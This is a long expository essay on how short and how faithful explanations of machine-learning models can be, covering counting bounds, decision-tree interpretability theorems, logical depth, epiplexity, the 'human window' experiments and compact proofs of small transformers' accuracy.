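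Rao gives the example of Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output, alongside requirements on accuracy. But the accuracy requirements apply to the system, and a rule can require an accurate system and a helpful explanation without requiring the two to agree on every input. Rao more modestly advises regulators who want explanations to specify both a maximum length and a tolerated error. This seems right, because a requirement for k bits and error δ is impossible to meet whenever k is less than κ_f(δ). Nobody can compute κ_f exactly, but finding an explanation that meets the requirement proves that it can be met.

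### Almost all policies have no short approximation

Allowing some error doesn't shorten the explanation of a typical policy much. With twenty binary inputs, a lookup table has N = 1,048,576 entries, so there are 2^N possible yes/no policies. One explanation can match at most 2^(N·H(δ)) of them within error δ, where H is the binary entropy function. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) explanations of k bits or less, so together they match at most 2^(k + 1 + N·H(δ)) policies. A typical policy therefore needs an explanation of at least about N(1 − H(δ)) bits, and fewer than one policy in a thousand has one more than eleven bits shorter than that.

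| Tolerated error (all inputs equally likely) | Minimum length in bits | Share of lookup table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 963,858 | 92% |
| 10% | 556,798 | 53% |
| 25% | 197,889 | 19% |
| 40% | 30,460 | 3% |
| 49% | 303 | 0.03% |

Even an explanation that is right only 51% of the time needs about 300 bits. The results of Vereshchagin and Vitányi imply that every policy, however irregular, has an explanation of about the length given in the table. This contradicts Rao's theorem that, for almost every policy, an explanation nearly as long as the lookup table still has an error of at least 25%. Rao's proof works only for explanations up to about 18% of the lookup table's length, and beyond 19% the claim is false.

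Trained models can have much shorter descriptions than typical policies. A network with 1,000 weights of eight bits each can be described exactly in 8,000 bits, plus a short program to run it. That is less than 1% of the length of the lookup table for twenty inputs. Such networks can implement at most about 2^8,000 of the 2^1,048,576 policies, a tiny fraction. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words has perhaps a trillion weights, but about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of 100 words.

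So the counting argument doesn't rule out a short explanation of a trained model, but the model's trillion weights are far too many numbers to serve as one. Shane Legg proved a theorem about predictors that addresses a separate question, whether good performance itself requires a long description.

### Smooth functions

Many models output a number that changes gradually with the inputs. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. Rao proves that any such function of d inputs between 0 and 1 has an explanation with worst-case error δ and a length of order

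(L/δ)^d · log(L/δ).

We can explain a function of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, by dividing the input space into a grid with m cubes along each side and stating the function's value at the centre of each cube. No point is further than √d/(2m) from the nearest centre, so if the function changes by at most L per unit of distance, the error is at most L√d/(2m). With L = 1 and a tolerated error of 0.1, this takes 64 cubes for two inputs and about 1.1 trillion for ten.

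The grid gives only an upper bound on the shortest length, so it doesn't support Rao's conclusion that any reasonably accurate explanation must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The average of ten inputs, for example, is a smooth function whose formula fits on one line. Rao also offers a lower bound, an error of at least order L/2^(k/d) for any k-bit explanation, but this fails for a constant function, which has a short explanation without error. Even if the bound held, the necessary length would grow only in proportion to d. Ten inputs and an error of L/10 would require roughly 33 bits.

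Some functions with many inputs have short explanations, but others need a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, even if they are smooth. Suppose we divide the ten-dimensional space into 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 cubes and put a bump in the middle of each, with a height of 0.125 and a slope of 1, pointing either up or down. Any two arrangements of bumps differ by 0.25 somewhere, so no explanation accurate to within 0.1 everywhere can fit both. There are 2^1,048,576 arrangements, and nearly all of them need about a million bits.

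An explanation can be shorter if it only has to cover the inputs that occur. Rao shows that if those inputs lie on a surface of lower dimension, that dimension replaces d in the exponent. For example, 1,000 measurements might vary in only ten independent ways. The explanation is then enormously shorter, but even in ten dimensions the grid above had a trillion cubes.

A local explanation, which covers only inputs near a particular one, can be shorter still. Within a distance of δ/L, a single number is enough. Rao claims that the length grows only logarithmically for larger neighbourhoods, but the proof leaves out the bits needed to store the value that the program must return for each subregion.

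### When a shallow decision tree is guaranteed

In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) ask which classifiers have simple approximations however the inputs are distributed. Their explanations are decision trees built from a chosen class H of simple yes/no tests, and they measure simplicity by depth, the largest number of tests on any path. Error is the probability that the tree and the classifier disagree on an input drawn from a given distribution.

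A classifier is *approximable* by H if, for every distribution and every error ε above zero, some finite tree, however deep, has an error of at most ε. It is *interpretable* by H if a single function f(ε) bounds the depth needed for every distribution once ε is small enough. It is *uniformly interpretable* if some such bound holds for every ε.

Their examples all use a ball of radius 1, which in two dimensions is a disc. The classifier says whether a point is inside.

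- If the tests can compare only the vertical coordinate with a threshold, the disc is not approximable. No tree can distinguish its centre from a point two units to the right, so if those two points each occur half the time, the error is 50%.
- If the tests can use any straight line, the disc is approximable but not interpretable. Trees can follow the edge as closely as we like, but when the inputs crowd closer to the edge, the trees have to become deeper, without limit.
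- If no inputs fall in a thin ring just outside the disc, it is uniformly interpretable. A polygon whose sides run through the empty ring separates inside from outside without error. For a ring of width 0.1, eight sides are enough, and for a width of 0.01, 23 are.

The VC dimension of H is the largest number of points that its tests can label in every possible way (three for straight lines in the plane). Bressan and colleagues prove that if this number is finite, every classifier is either not approximable, approximable but not interpretable, or uniformly interpretable at a constant depth that depends on neither the distribution nor the error. There are therefore no grades between the last two cases in which depth grows slowly for some classifiers and quickly for others.

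Suppose no fixed tree depth achieves an error a little better than chance, such as 40%, on every distribution. Then for each depth there is a distribution on which all trees of that depth do worse. Bressan and colleagues mix these distributions with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A tree with a very small error on the mixture must have an error below 40% even on a distribution with a small weight. For any proposed depth limit f(ε), Bressan and colleagues can choose distributions that need more depth than it allows, so the classifier isn't interpretable.

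Now suppose some depth D does achieve 40% error on every distribution. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, from game theory, for any finite sample of inputs there is a way to draw trees of depth D at random so that each input has at least a 60% chance of a correct answer. If we draw enough trees, their majority vote is right on the whole sample. Because the VC dimension is finite, the number of trees needed, r, doesn't depend on the size of the sample. We can combine them by attaching a copy of the second tree to every end of the first, and so on, which gives a single tree of depth at most rD. A smaller tolerated error requires a larger sample, but no more depth.

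For classes with infinite VC dimension, Bressan and colleagues prove that depth does not need to grow faster than log(1/ε), but they leave open whether constant depth is also enough for these classes. They extend the three-way division to other measures, including circuit size.

The theorem doesn't establish whether the constant is small enough to be useful. Every policy on ten on/off sensors has a tree of depth ten that reads all of them, which is just a lookup table. Every such policy is therefore uniformly interpretable, even one whose outputs were chosen by coin tosses. For parity, no shallower tree beats chance when all patterns are equally likely. The constant in the proof can also be huge, because the bound on r depends on a quantity that may approach 2^(V+1), where V is the VC dimension of the trees of depth D. If V is 20, 2^(V+1) is about two million.

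Constant depth doesn't imply constant description length, either. In one of their examples, the classifier picks out the number 0, and each test checks whether a number lies between 1 and some n. For the distribution they choose, one test achieves any desired accuracy, but n has to grow as the tolerated error shrinks. The depth stays at one while n takes more digits to write.

Bressan and colleagues also set aside how much computation it takes to find the tree. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer studied this in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) for random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote. They looked for the smallest single tree that gives the same output as the forest on every possible input. They proved that finding this tree is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast in every case, and that even checking whether a given tree matches the forest is NP-hard. The depth of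 the smallest tree is at most the sum of the depths of the forest's trees, which is 2,500 for 500 trees of depth five. It usually reaches that limit only in specially constructed cases, and their algorithm found provably smallest trees for many real data sets.

### Which inputs, and which kind of error

An explanation that copies a model exactly on every possible input has to cover many cases that never arise, which makes it longer. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) notes that trees built as exact copies contain many regions that don't help to classify any samples.

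An explanation's average error depends on how often each input occurs. If all the valve's patterns are equally common, the parity rule has an average error of 0.5%. If the sensors show one of the exceptional patterns throughout every night, the rule is wrong about half the time. If the exceptions never occur, its average error is zero. Its worst-case error over all patterns is 1 in all three cases, and only adding the exceptions to the rule reduces it to zero.

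We often don't know which inputs a model will receive, and an explanation that fits familiar inputs may fail on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to predict the right closing bracket in strings of balanced brackets, with twenty types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the vectors that determine how strongly each earlier bracket affects the prediction. With only four dimensions left, the simplified model agreed with the original nearly 100% of the time on strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original model was still almost always right, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's.

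A simplification can also lead people to overestimate a model. Friedman and colleagues tried a second simplification, in which only the highest-scoring earlier bracket counts. It matched the original model except on strings nested more deeply than those in training, where it was slightly more accurate.

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a more gradual decline. The researchers fitted a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's internal activity as a few active items from a large learned dictionary, to a small network with 256 hidden units. The explanation became steadily less faithful as they moved the inputs further from those used for fitting. Adapting the autoencoder to the new inputs removed almost all of this loss of faithfulness. But if each set of inputs needs its own adaptation, the length of an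 explanation that covers all the sets must include every adaptation.

### Measured sizes

In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared twelve ways to replace a forest of 500 trees with a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it. They measured the surrogates' size and faithfulness on eleven simulated tasks and 67 public data sets. On the simulated tasks with numerical outputs, the most compact method used three or four decisions, and several others used fewer than ten.

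The largest surrogates were often among the least faithful. One method picks the tree in the forest that is most similar to the rest. On one simulated task this tree had 671 decisions, yet its predictions were further from the forest's than those of any other method. The variables it used did match the forest's most closely, which is what the method selects for, so the extra length provided a different kind of faithfulness. The tree also used all 92 variables that had no effect on the outcome.

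A method called SLIM, which builds a small tree with a separate formula at the end of each branch, matched the model's predictions most closely on 23 of the 28 public data sets with numerical outputs. Mairhöfer and colleagues measure its size by counting only the splits, and acknowledge that this leaves out the formulas. With 100 variables, a tree with nine splits could have ten formulas containing about a thousand numbers in total. Another method often made no splits, so its measured size was zero even though it contained a complete linear formula. Until researchers count such formulas in the same units as splits, we can't tell from these results how much longer an explanation must be to achieve SLIM's greater faithfulness.

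## Short descriptions that take long to use

Even a full count of splits and formulas would leave out the work of applying them. A very short explanation can take an enormous amount of work to use, and perfect chess is the clearest example.

To play chess perfectly, a program can try every legal move, every reply, every answer to that reply, and so on until each game ends. It then works backwards and picks the move with the best result it can force. According to Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, a few hundred bytes are enough to encode the rules of chess, so the whole program might take 4,000 bits. But if each position offers about 30 moves and a game lasts 80, there are around 10¹¹⁸ games to check. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ a second would need 10¹⁰⁰ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. The program describes perfect play exactly, yet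 nobody can use it to find the best first move. ("Always force the best possible result" is shorter still, but it only states the goal.)

Trained models can have short, slow descriptions too. AlphaZero, a system from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, and its network has tens of millions of weights. A program containing the rules of chess, the training method and the seed for the random numbers would be far shorter than a list of those weights. If the arithmetic is reproducible, running the program gives every weight exactly, so the description matches every layer of the network as well as its output. But running it takes thousands of hours on specialised chips and produces only the network that needed explaining.

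Lipton distinguishes the size of a model from the work of running it, and either can be large while the other is small. A decision tree for the parity of ten sensors contains 1,023 tests, but any one pattern passes through only ten of them. Merging the branches that continue in the same way leaves a diagram with only 19 tests, but it is no quicker to use because every pattern still passes through ten. The chess program is smaller than most useful decision trees, but it is impossible to run to the end.

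### Putting a price on time

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed *logical depth* in 1988 to measure how much computation lies behind an object. *Measuring complexity* (2019) gives a simple version, in which the depth of a string x at significance level s is

D_s(x) = min { T(p) : p produces x, |p| ≤ K(x) + s }.

Here |p| is the length of a program p, T(p) is the number of steps it takes, and K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x. The depth of x is the running time of the fastest program that outputs x and is within s bits of the shortest. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) notes that without the allowance of s bits, a small change in the string or the computer could change the depth drastically.

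Depth measures only running time. A million zeros are shallow because a short loop prints them quickly. Bennett explains in *Complexity in the Universe* that a million coin tosses are shallow too, because a program that simply contains them prints them just as quickly. A string is deep if a short program prints it slowly and no program of similar length prints it quickly. One candidate in *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* is the sequence of values taken by the centre cell in a row of cells that starts in a simple pattern and changes by a fixed rule. The procedure can be described in a line or two, but the pattern widens as it runs, so a million bits take about a trillion updates. Nobody has proved that there is no faster way to compute them.

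Depth alone can't rank explanations, because a table of coin tosses is about as shallow as a table of zeros. Depth also includes the time needed to write out the whole string, but an operator at the valve needs only one entry.

Bennett's *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) mentions an extreme case of a compact description that is too slow to use. Suppose we want to know which programs of up to 30 bits eventually stop. A lookup table would need about two billion entries, but the same information is in the first 30 bits of Chaitin's omega, the probability that a computer fed with random bits eventually stops. To extract it, we run all programs side by side and add up the probabilities of those that have stopped, until the sum reaches the number given by those 30 bits. Any program of up to 30 bits that is still running will then run forever, because if it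 stopped, its probability would push the sum past omega. As the number of bits increases, the waiting time grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

Leonid Levin combined length and time in a single number:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t : p produces x in t steps }.

Adding log₂ t to a program's length |p| suits a machine that searches for programs. If the machine gives each program a share of its time proportional to 2^(−|p|), it reaches x after about 2^|p| × t steps, whose logarithm is |p| + log₂ t. For a reader, this measure gives time much too little weight. The 10¹¹⁸ games that a perfect chess player must check add only about 400 bits to the 4,000-bit program. If a person takes a second over each step, an hour's work adds less than 12 bits, or about a character and a half of text.

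A variant by Eric Allender adds t itself, and defines t as the time needed to produce any single bit of the string. This is closer to what a reader does, but it reverses the ranking of descriptions. Chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, so a lookup table for perfect play scores a few times 10⁴⁵, far less than the 10¹¹⁸ for search. Whether search or the table is simpler therefore depends on how many steps we count as equal to one bit. Bennett considers any such exchange rate arbitrary and keeps description length and running time separate. That also seems safer for explanations, because a reader can run out of either memory or time.

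Programs that learn rules for people also face this choice. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, point out that a learner that minimises only the length of its rules will choose insertion sort over quick sort. Insertion sort has shorter rules, but it needs about 250,000 comparisons to sort a thousand items, while quick sort needs about 11,000.

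### Fixing the time instead

Finzi and colleagues set a time limit and ask what the best description within it looks like. Let X be data drawn from some source. Among all programs P that run within time T and assign probabilities to the data, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where E is the average over the source. This is the two-part code with a time limit. They call the length of P* the *epiplexity* of the data and the second term its *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity is meant to capture the structure that an observer with limited time can find, while the entropy is whatever still looks random. A time limit rules out the search program for chess, so a good description has to be longer. This is how they account for AlphaZero's millions of weights, given that the rules and the training method take so little space.

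Epiplexity and Levin's measure differ on pseudorandom numbers. A good generator turns a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. The generator and seed are short, and the generator runs quickly, so Levin's measure of the output is a few thousand bits at most. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to efficient programs, the time-bounded entropy is close to the full million bits and the epiplexity is close to a constant, which means the observer finds almost no structure.

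That result depends on the observer not knowing the seed. Suppose a valve policy takes its lookup table from such a generator. Someone who studies the policy from outside will find no rule, but an engineer who knows the seed can give a short explanation that is easy to run. In this example, epiplexity measures what a reader could discover, while Levin's measure is closer to what a reader could use after being given the explanation.

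Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks, since nobody can search through all programs. Their simplest estimate adds up the gap between the network's error at each point in training and its final error. One experiment used rows of 64 cells, each on or off, with an eight-bit rule that determines a cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They trained the networks to predict the row 48 steps after a given starting row.

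- Under rule 15, the networks quickly learned to predict perfectly, and both measures were low.
- Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the entropy was high and the epiplexity was close to zero.
- Under rule 54, they improved slowly throughout training, which gave high epiplexity and moderate entropy.

Rule 15 is easy to predict because each cell becomes the opposite of its left-hand neighbour at every step. After 48 steps the reversals cancel, and the row has moved 48 places to the right. A reader can therefore skip the 3,072 cell updates, but nobody knows a comparable shortcut for rule 30.

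The near-zero epiplexity of rule 30 means that the networks could do no better than guess, not that the rule has a simple, useful explanation, so epiplexity has to be read together with entropy. The estimates also apply only to the kind of network used. Applying the rule directly to the whole data set takes about five billion cell updates, which is far less computation than training a network. By the formal definition, then, all three rules have low epiplexity and no entropy at that time limit.

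In a second experiment, some networks had to predict the result of 64 steps of rule 54 at once, while others wrote out every fourth row along the way. With little computation, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose as they apparently learned more of the moving patterns that the rule produces. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step networks suddenly overtook them and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because these networks had learned the short rule itself. The direct networks spent less time on each prediction but needed a longer description. It is unproven how common large effects of this kind are. Finzi and colleagues prove only that, if certain cryptographic functions exist, some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size.

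### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

People often want an answer to a particular question about a model, so *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how hard it is for a computer to answer such questions. For a given question, one type is more interpretable than another if answering the question for the first type is a problem in an easier complexity class.

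They studied decision trees, decision diagrams, perceptrons (which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold) and neural networks with several layers, all with yes/no inputs and outputs. In the table, "fast" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The other entries name classes for which no method is fast in every case, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

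| Question about one input | Trees and diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can changing at most k features flip the output? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do some k features suffice to fix the output? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (probably harder than NP) |
| Does this particular set of features suffice? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs give "yes"? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

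Simple, fast methods can find the smallest change that flips the output of a decision tree or a perceptron. For a decision tree, a computer starts at the ends of the branches and works upwards, recording at each test the fewest changes that would reach a different answer. For a perceptron, it ranks the features by how strongly they support the current output and flips the top k.

These results agree with the common belief that trees are easier to interpret than neural networks. But even with a tree, a reader who can follow a decision step by step has no quick way to find the shortest reason for it. That problem is easier for perceptrons than for trees, but counting is harder, so neither is more interpretable overall.

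Barceló and colleagues also compared shallow and deep networks, using a finer scale of difficulty for the first question. If a further assumption about that scale holds and the number of digits in each weight is limited, networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36.

Worst-case results are weak evidence about a particular model. They show that no method is fast for every network of a given type, but the hard cases may differ greatly from trained networks. For the valve network, a computer can answer all four questions by trying all 1,024 patterns. "Fast" is also relative to the size of the model. A decision tree for the parity of 50 sensors has about 10¹⁵ tests, while a network needs only 50 hidden units, so converting the network into a tree to make questions easier would not be worthwhile. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge the worst-case limitation, and they don't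 claim that their notion is definitive, since most definitions of interpretability refer to people. Their results concern a computer's work, which may differ greatly from a person's.

### Michie's human window

A lookup table for chess is too large for a person to remember, and a full search takes too long to carry out. In the early 1980s Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, called the region between these extremes the "human window". Programs in this region are small enough for a person to remember and quick enough to execute.

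In the early 1960s Michie built a machine out of matchboxes that learned noughts and crosses, with one box for each essentially different position. Later, researchers trained decision trees to classify chess endgames by the number of moves needed to win. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) reports that the trees' complexity made them hard for chess experts to understand. To stay within human limits, another system allowed only about seven clauses in each definition, based on psychologists' estimate of how many items short-term memory can hold.

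Michie also proposed a test he called Ultra-Strong Machine Learning. A learning program passes if people who study its rules become better at the task than people who learn without them.

### Rules that help and rules that harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues defined the window by two measurable bounds. They measure the effect of an explanation as the accuracy of people who studied it minus the accuracy of people who learned from examples alone. A negative effect means the explanation did harm.

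The first bound limits how many possible rule sets a learner can search through. Suppose each clause follows one of m templates, with one conclusion and at most j conditions, and draws on p basic relations. If people can understand at most n clauses, the bound is

B = mⁿ × p^((1+j)n).

In the experiments, m was 4, p was 2 and j was 2. Each clause then multiplies the number of possibilities by 32, so four clauses give about a million. In base-2 logarithms, that is five bits per clause, or 20 bits in all. This bound is therefore a limit on description length, in a language made of the templates and relations. Rules that exceed it are predicted to do harm.

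For the second bound, on execution, Ai and colleagues count the symbols in every statement that someone would have to evaluate while applying the rules. Writing down a position takes ten symbols, one for each of the nine squares and one for the label, and working out a single move takes 34. They predict that a rule won't help unless applying it takes fewer symbols than solving the problem from the game's rules alone.

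Their first three trials used noughts and crosses, with university students, German schoolchildren and online workers. They found no consistent effect, which they attributed partly to adults already knowing the game. They then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players capture nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Each winning set of territories corresponds to a winning line in noughts and crosses, but players don't see the grid.

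A learning program supplied the rules for winning. A player wins in one move by completing a line, and in two by first making a move that leaves them with two pairs and their opponent with none. A pair is two marks in a line whose third square is empty. The rule for winning in three moves builds on the rule for winning in two and has seven clauses when written out in full.

Each player answered 15 test questions, trained on nine examples, then answered rotated and reflected versions of the same 15. Everyone saw the correct answers during training, but only the taught group saw the rules in words and pictures. Ai and colleagues analysed results from 58 of the 90 online workers. These 58 had middling initial scores, and there were 29 in each group.

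| Positions | Place in the window | Result for the taught group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Win in one move | Rule no cheaper to apply than the bare rules of the game | No better than the untaught group |
| Win in two moves | Inside both bounds | Better than the untaught group (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Too many clauses | Worse after the explanations (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues conclude that players taught the three-move rule did worse than untaught players. In the detailed results, however, they report the significant change as a fall in the taught group's own score. A separate trial with students was inconclusive because it compared seven taught students with two untaught ones.

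The pattern fits the window, but the experiment is a weak test of where the window begins and ends. It used only three rules, one for each region. The three-move rule was the longest and also required players to look furthest ahead, so we can't tell which caused the harm. The one-move rule may have helped even though the group of 29 showed no significant gain. The two-move rule's benefit would not be significant by the usual standard if we corrected for testing three kinds of position.

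The first bound wasn't an independent prediction either, because Ai and colleagues estimated it from the same participants' written descriptions of their strategies. The online workers rarely gave more than two clauses' worth of the three-move rule, and the students rarely more than four, so Ai and colleagues set the bounds at two and four. Nobody gave a high-quality description of the rule. The limit that was supposed to explain why the rule did harm therefore came from the same people's difficulty in describing it. A stronger test would estimate the bound on one task and use it to predict the results on another.

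The experiment gives some evidence that a correct rule can make people who have studied it only briefly worse at a task. This casts doubt on the assumption that a faithful explanation is at worst useless. We can't infer from the experiment how many clauses are too many for an engineer with a week to study a model, or how much complexity is too much in an explanation that isn't a set of logical rules.

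The limit probably also depends on what people learn first. In the later study of sorting, Ai and colleagues taught people with no background in programming to merge two sorted lists and to sort a single list. Those who learned merging first understood the material better than those who learned sorting first. The proposed reason is that someone who already knows how to merge has fewer sorting rules to search through, much as parity becomes short to write once exclusive-or is defined. In the earlier Island Game paper, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues had suggested breaking complex rules into smaller parts and teaching the simplest first.

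## Proof length and surprise as measures of an explanation

The rules for the Island Game describe how to win, regardless of who or what is playing. Similarly, most of the explanations measured so far, such as decision trees, formulas and two-part codes, reproduce a model's outputs without referring to its weights. "Parity with five exceptions" predicts every output of the small valve network, but it fits any other network with the same outputs equally well, so it doesn't explain why these 181 weights and thresholds produce parity.

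Two newer proposals measure explanations of that second kind. One counts the steps it takes to prove from the weights that the network behaves as it does. The other measures how surprising the behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation.

The simplest proof for the valve network runs it on all 1,024 patterns, which takes 168,960 multiplications. A shorter proof, of a few hundred steps, follows how the network computes parity. The ten counting units respond only to how many sensors are on, so checking eleven cases (zero to ten) confirms that together they give the parity. Each of the other five units can fire on only one pattern, so the network departs from parity on at most five patterns, which gives an accuracy of at least 99.5%.

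A proof has to allow for the worst that any unchecked part could do, so we can't usefully shorten this one further by ignoring the five units, even though they hardly ever fire. If we left them unchecked, we would have to assume they could fire on any pattern and reverse any output, and the proven accuracy would fall to zero.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this approach on 151 small transformers. Each one takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 as input and has to output the largest. The roughly 16.8 million possible inputs are few enough to test them all, and the transformers are right on 99.92% of them on average.

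The researchers first worked out how one of the networks does this. It has a single attention head, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number dominates the average, and the network copies whichever number dominates. The other networks turned out to work the same way.

Each proof consists of a program and an argument. The program computes a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, and the argument shows that this bound holds for any network of this design. Gross and colleagues approximate the proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations the program performs. A program that always returns 0% gives a valid bound with no operations. At the other extreme, a brute-force program tries every input and returns the exact accuracy.

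They built 102 strategies in all. Their cubic strategy relies on the head taking an average. If the network is right on sequences that contain only the largest number, the last number and one other, it is also right on sequences that mix several of those other numbers. The program therefore has to consider only triples of numbers. The sub-cubic strategies consider pairs, and assume the worst about any third number that is well below the largest.

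| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention | 2²² (4 million) | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| The same, with cheaper error bounds | 2²¹ (2 million) | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the brute-force proof and loses less than five percentage points. Shortening it by another factor of 16 loses another 25 points.

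Knowledge of the network can improve a bound without lengthening the proof. Suppose a program needs the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but trying every triple would take too much computation. It can minimise f and g separately, but the two minima may occur at different values of y, which makes the bound too low. If g depends mostly on y, the program can move g's average over z into the first term, leaving only a small remainder to minimise separately. The researchers knew from studying the weights which parts of the network behave like g. This trick raised the sub-cubic proof's bound from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about the same number of operations.

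To measure understanding directly, Gross and colleagues define the *unexplained dimensionality* of a proof as the number of free values still needed to describe the network's behaviour completely, assuming the proof is right about the network's structure. A brute-force proof assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ values.

They found that shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, and they describe the correlation as suggestive. The correlation depends on the large differences between the first few rows of the table. Among the short proofs, one with 2¹² unexplained dimensions takes twice as many operations as one with 2¹³, which is the opposite of the overall trend. The network has only 8,320 weights, fewer than the number of values the cubic proof leaves unexplained.

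A better test keeps the proof length fixed. Some of the short proofs replace the table of attention scores with a simple approximation, which is closer to the actual table in some networks than in others. The closer the approximation was, the higher the proven accuracy, but even for the proof strategy with the clearest trend, closeness accounted for only about 41% of the variation in proven accuracy.

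Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs because they test accuracy and simplicity together. But simplicity here means a saving in computation. A person would read the argument about the program rather than two million arithmetic operations, and the measure doesn't include the length of that argument.

### Why small errors spoil short proofs

The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying several matrices together. The product is very simple, with one component about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing it with that component alone causes little error. But computing the product takes a lot of computation, so a shorter proof would simplify each matrix before multiplying. Each simplification also causes little error, but the proof then has to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that the resulting error bound was orders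 of magnitude larger than the actual error, and that the proof could then guarantee only a trivial accuracy.

A thousand errors of 0.001 with random signs typically add up to about 0.03, but the worst case is 1. The gap widens with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a bound for an explanation that covers every layer of a network:

εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + ηₗ.

Here εₗ is the error at layer l, ηₗ is the new error introduced there, and Kₗ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If every layer adds an error of 0.01 and can magnify differences by a factor of three, the bound after ten layers is 295. The real error may be tiny, because most differences don't lie in the direction that the layer magnifies most. A proof would have to establish that fact in order to use it, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why the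 errors don't build up.

Later work has extended the proofs to other small networks. In one case, two teams had disagreed about how networks combine the elements of a mathematical group. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed and turned all three accounts into proofs. For the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, the new account gave a proof that ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They couldn't get a useful bound from either earlier account alone. This is evidence for the new account, though a better proof might still get one from the old accounts. A false explanation can't inflate the result, because the program must return a valid lower bound whatever explanation it receives.

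Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a network that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 59. Earlier researchers had described what its middle layer does only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues showed that the layer approximates an integral, much as a student estimates the area under a curve with rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and the integral is

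∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

taken over a full circle, where a and b are the inputs, c is a candidate answer, k is a frequency and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Because the error of such an estimate depends on how the rectangles are spaced, a program can bound it from the weights without trying all 3,481 inputs. The standard for success was modest, since any proven error smaller than the quantity itself counted.

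In all these cases, people had to write the proof by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a way to automate this with crosscoders, which are like sparse autoencoders but use a single set of features for many layers. The main experiments used a language model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. The errors were small enough to prove useful things about single layers, but not about the whole model. Much of the error arose because several features affect the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total input from features to a neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised that share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, and to 80% if its reconstruction error was allowed to grow by a fifth.

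### Heuristic explanations and surprise

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that supported the work on compact proofs, considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) points out that a lack of structure is hard to prove even in simple cases. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although that is the obvious estimate if we treat the digits as random.

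The Center calls an estimate of this kind a *heuristic explanation*. It rests on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. Unlike a proof, it can turn out to be wrong when someone notices something new. For one of the maximum-finding networks, the Center's heuristic explanation came much closer to the true accuracy than the short proofs did, because it used an estimate of the errors rather than a worst-case bound.

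Without a proof, we need some other way to judge how good an explanation is. The Center proposes *surprise accounting*, which measures surprise in bits. A fact with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a fact with an even chance of being false carries one. The formula is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

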